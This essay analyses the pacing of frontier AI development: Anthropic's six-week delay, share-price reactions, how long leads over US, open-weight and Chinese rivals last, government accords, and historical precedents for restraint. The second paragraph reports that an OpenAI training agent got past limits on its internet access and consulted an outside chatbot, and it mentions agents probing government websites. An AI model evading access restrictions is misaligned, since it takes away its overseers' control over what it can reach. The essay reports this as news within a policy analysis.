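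Nobody outside the company has measured either loss, and Amodei has an interest in describing them as large. But leads between American companies usually last about four months, so his account is plausible. The loss was not permanent. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 65 points, against 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 61 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

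OpenAI paused some work in September for a different reason. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

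The race model doesn't predict this pause, because neither OpenAI's lead nor its hostility to rivals had obviously changed. The incidents had probably raised OpenAI's estimate of the danger, which would make waiting more attractive in the two-country example. The pause did not keep OpenAI off the frontier for long, as GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the index within eight weeks of the announcement.

Google kept releasing models throughout this period, with four in about seven weeks according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first limited it to trusted cyber defenders, according to El Balad's *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا*. On 13 October it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 10 November, Hydrogen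 on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

Google accepts limits on access, since it reserved a cyber version of Neon for vetted defenders. It has been less wary of self-improvement, the process that Amodei most wants to slow. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's rapid progress. Amodei published his essay the next day.

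### How investors reacted to Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing on the Nasdaq. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the share sale raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering. If competitive pressure from investors were overwhelming, this would have been an obvious time for it to appear.

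The shares rose instead. Reports give gains of 7% to 16%, mostly because they describe different times of the same day:

| Time on 30 November | Price | Gain on the previous close of $91.88 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Not given | About 7% | Nolan |
| Early trading | $98.85 | About 8% | The Straits Times |
| By 18:27 UTC | $102.32 | 11.4% | EconoTimes |
| Close | $106.45 | 15.9% | MarketBeat, AiSeek |

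Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and The Straits Times wrote while the market was open. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) calls $102.32 the closing price, but its timestamp is about two and a half hours before the market closed. The last figure comes from MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

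Other causes probably explain much of the rise. The index company MSCI was about to add Anthropic to its global indexes, which requires funds that track them to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) notes that the price had risen about 11% on the Friday before the essay. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Careful investors also already knew about the delay from the company's October prospectus.

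The share price therefore suggests only that a six-week delay did not alarm investors, at least while Anthropic was leading and its existing products were selling. It can't show that they welcomed the delay. A longer delay, or one during which a rival pulled ahead, would be much more likely to alarm them.

### How much time a lead buys

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* also quotes him as saying that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that a country with a two-year lead might use six months of it for safety. The same share of a seven-month lead would be less than two months, roughly the length of Anthropic's delay.

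Epoch AI's estimates are in the same range, with the best open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's average of about seven months for Chinese models, and would add about two months because American companies often wait before releasing finished models. The four-month and seven-month figures are hard to reconcile, since Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, but the figures may cover different periods or tests.

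If a developer loses a day of its lead for each day it waits, and "a few months" means three, the remaining leads are:

| Competitor | Lead | Left after six weeks | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another US company | About 3 months | 1.6 months | None |
| Best open-weight model | About 4 months | 2.6 months | 1 month |
| Chinese models, Epoch's measure | About 7 months | 5.6 months | 4 months |
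| Chinese models, Amodei's account | 6 to 12 months | 4.6 to 10.6 months | 3 to 9 months |

A single wait before using a new model sets a company back less than this, because researchers can keep using the previous one. But if the rule applies to every generation, the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They stress that these delays are small compared with the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. But the delays are large compared with the gap between American companies. A company that observed the 60-day rule alone could lose its whole lead, while the 14-day rule that Anthropic has adopted would probably leave it some.

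The same leads determine how long a use limit can protect anyone. When Anthropic reserves a hacking ability for defenders, attackers lack it only until a less careful developer matches it. According to Amodei's figures, that takes a few months if another American company releases its model freely. If all the American companies hold back, an open-weight model catches up in about four months by Epoch's measure, and a Chinese company catches up in 6 to 12 months according to Amodei. An open-weight release also ends the protection permanently, because nobody can recall the model.

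Defenders can use only part of a developer's lead. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February, but its partners got access in April, about two months into that lead. A leak can shorten the remaining time further. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

A few months is long enough to repair much important software and distribute the fixes, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing, but far too short to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations. Defences in biology may require new vaccines and factories, so a four-month use limit would protect very little there unless people had begun building those defences earlier.

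Reserving a model can also lengthen a lead, because rivals learn from the models they can use. Chinese developers train their models on American models' answers, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and adopt methods that have already worked elsewhere. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a US think tank, that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that copying answers closes about half of that lead. If American companies kept their models private for another six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' worth fewer new models to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

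This makes a use or access limit less damaging than Amodei's figures suggest, but only if all the leading companies adopt one. If Anthropic withholds a model and Google releases a similar one, Chinese developers can copy Google's. Limits on research, by contrast, slow the leaders' actual progress. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument about safety rules, and puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold.

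### What governments were willing to do

Companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down. In September Amodei proposed that they coordinate on safety standards. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that he thought this would probably need exemptions from US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him, but this did not bind either company to a slower schedule.

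A law would solve this problem within one country because every company would have to wait, whether or not it trusted the others to. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about national regulation for that reason. He finds it natural for a government to require detailed safety evidence from a company that might endanger everyone, as it does from nuclear power station operators.

President Trump has refused to use the government's power in this way. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", Common Dreams reports. He seems to have meant all AI, because he had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The speech is therefore poor evidence of what he would do about a system that could overpower the government, though it clearly shows that he did not want to slow the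 industry.

A week later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help outsiders notice that a company had broken its own safety rules, but they don't limit what it may build or how it may use its models. The accord is also legally unenforceable, so a company that fell behind could leave it. Amodei was still asking Congress for binding rules at the end of November.

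Amodei would let the US slow down only as far as its lead over China allows, and he wants tighter controls on chips and on copying to protect that lead. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is large enough for more caution than Amodei suggests. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If so, Amodei's objection is about trust and verification, which a treaty could address. Otherwise, even a perfectly reliable treaty would not persuade him.

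Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either government to wait or let either check whether the other is waiting.

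Chinese intentions are also uncertain. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy and are not pursuing AGI. If he is right, American developers may be racing partly because they overestimate China's pursuit of AGI, and mutual restraint may be easier than they assume. But Chinese companies can have aims of their own, and a government can change its policy quickly if it comes to believe that AGI would decide which country is stronger.

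### Technologies that people held back

Carlsmith thinks serious restraint is possible, though far from certain. Political opinion may change as AI affects more people's lives, and the concentrated supply of chips gives governments some leverage. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of what people can do under threat. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

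He also warns that a restraint strong enough to work worldwide could give whoever enforces it a dangerous amount of power. He thinks even a partial restraint could be useful if it gave researchers more time at the most dangerous stage.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, collected some more direct historical precedents in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to challenge the idea that nobody can stop a valuable technology. They include human cloning and some early genetic engineering. In 1974 biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met the next year at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with safety rules. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996.

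*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, makes the related argument that restraint has probably been more common than it appears, because a technology that people abandon leaves fewer traces than one they build. Nuclear weapons, for example, have spread much less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

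These cases are less encouraging for AI than they seem. A country gains little money or power by cloning people, whereas Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in a single quarter, according to MarketBeat, and companies and governments expect far more from later systems. Some abandoned technologies also had little left to offer, so they are almost no evidence of whether people can resist something they badly want. The United States, for example, gave up on nuclear-powered bombers in 1961, when long-range missiles could do much the same job.

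The biologists at Asilomar gave up work they wanted to do, but only for about a year, and they were a small community whose members mostly knew each other. Their halt resembles Anthropic's delay more than a lasting rule that reserves a technology for necessary tasks. They resumed the work once they had agreed on precautions. AI developers would find this harder because they don't yet agree on what precautions would be enough.

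Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for restraint under strong temptation, since many countries that could have built them, and had military reasons to, did not. But inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium more easily than for copies of a finished AI model. Many countries also went without the bomb because an ally promised to defend them. The countries that already had the bomb kept it, and a similar bargain over AI would leave the most powerful systems with the companies and governments that built them first.
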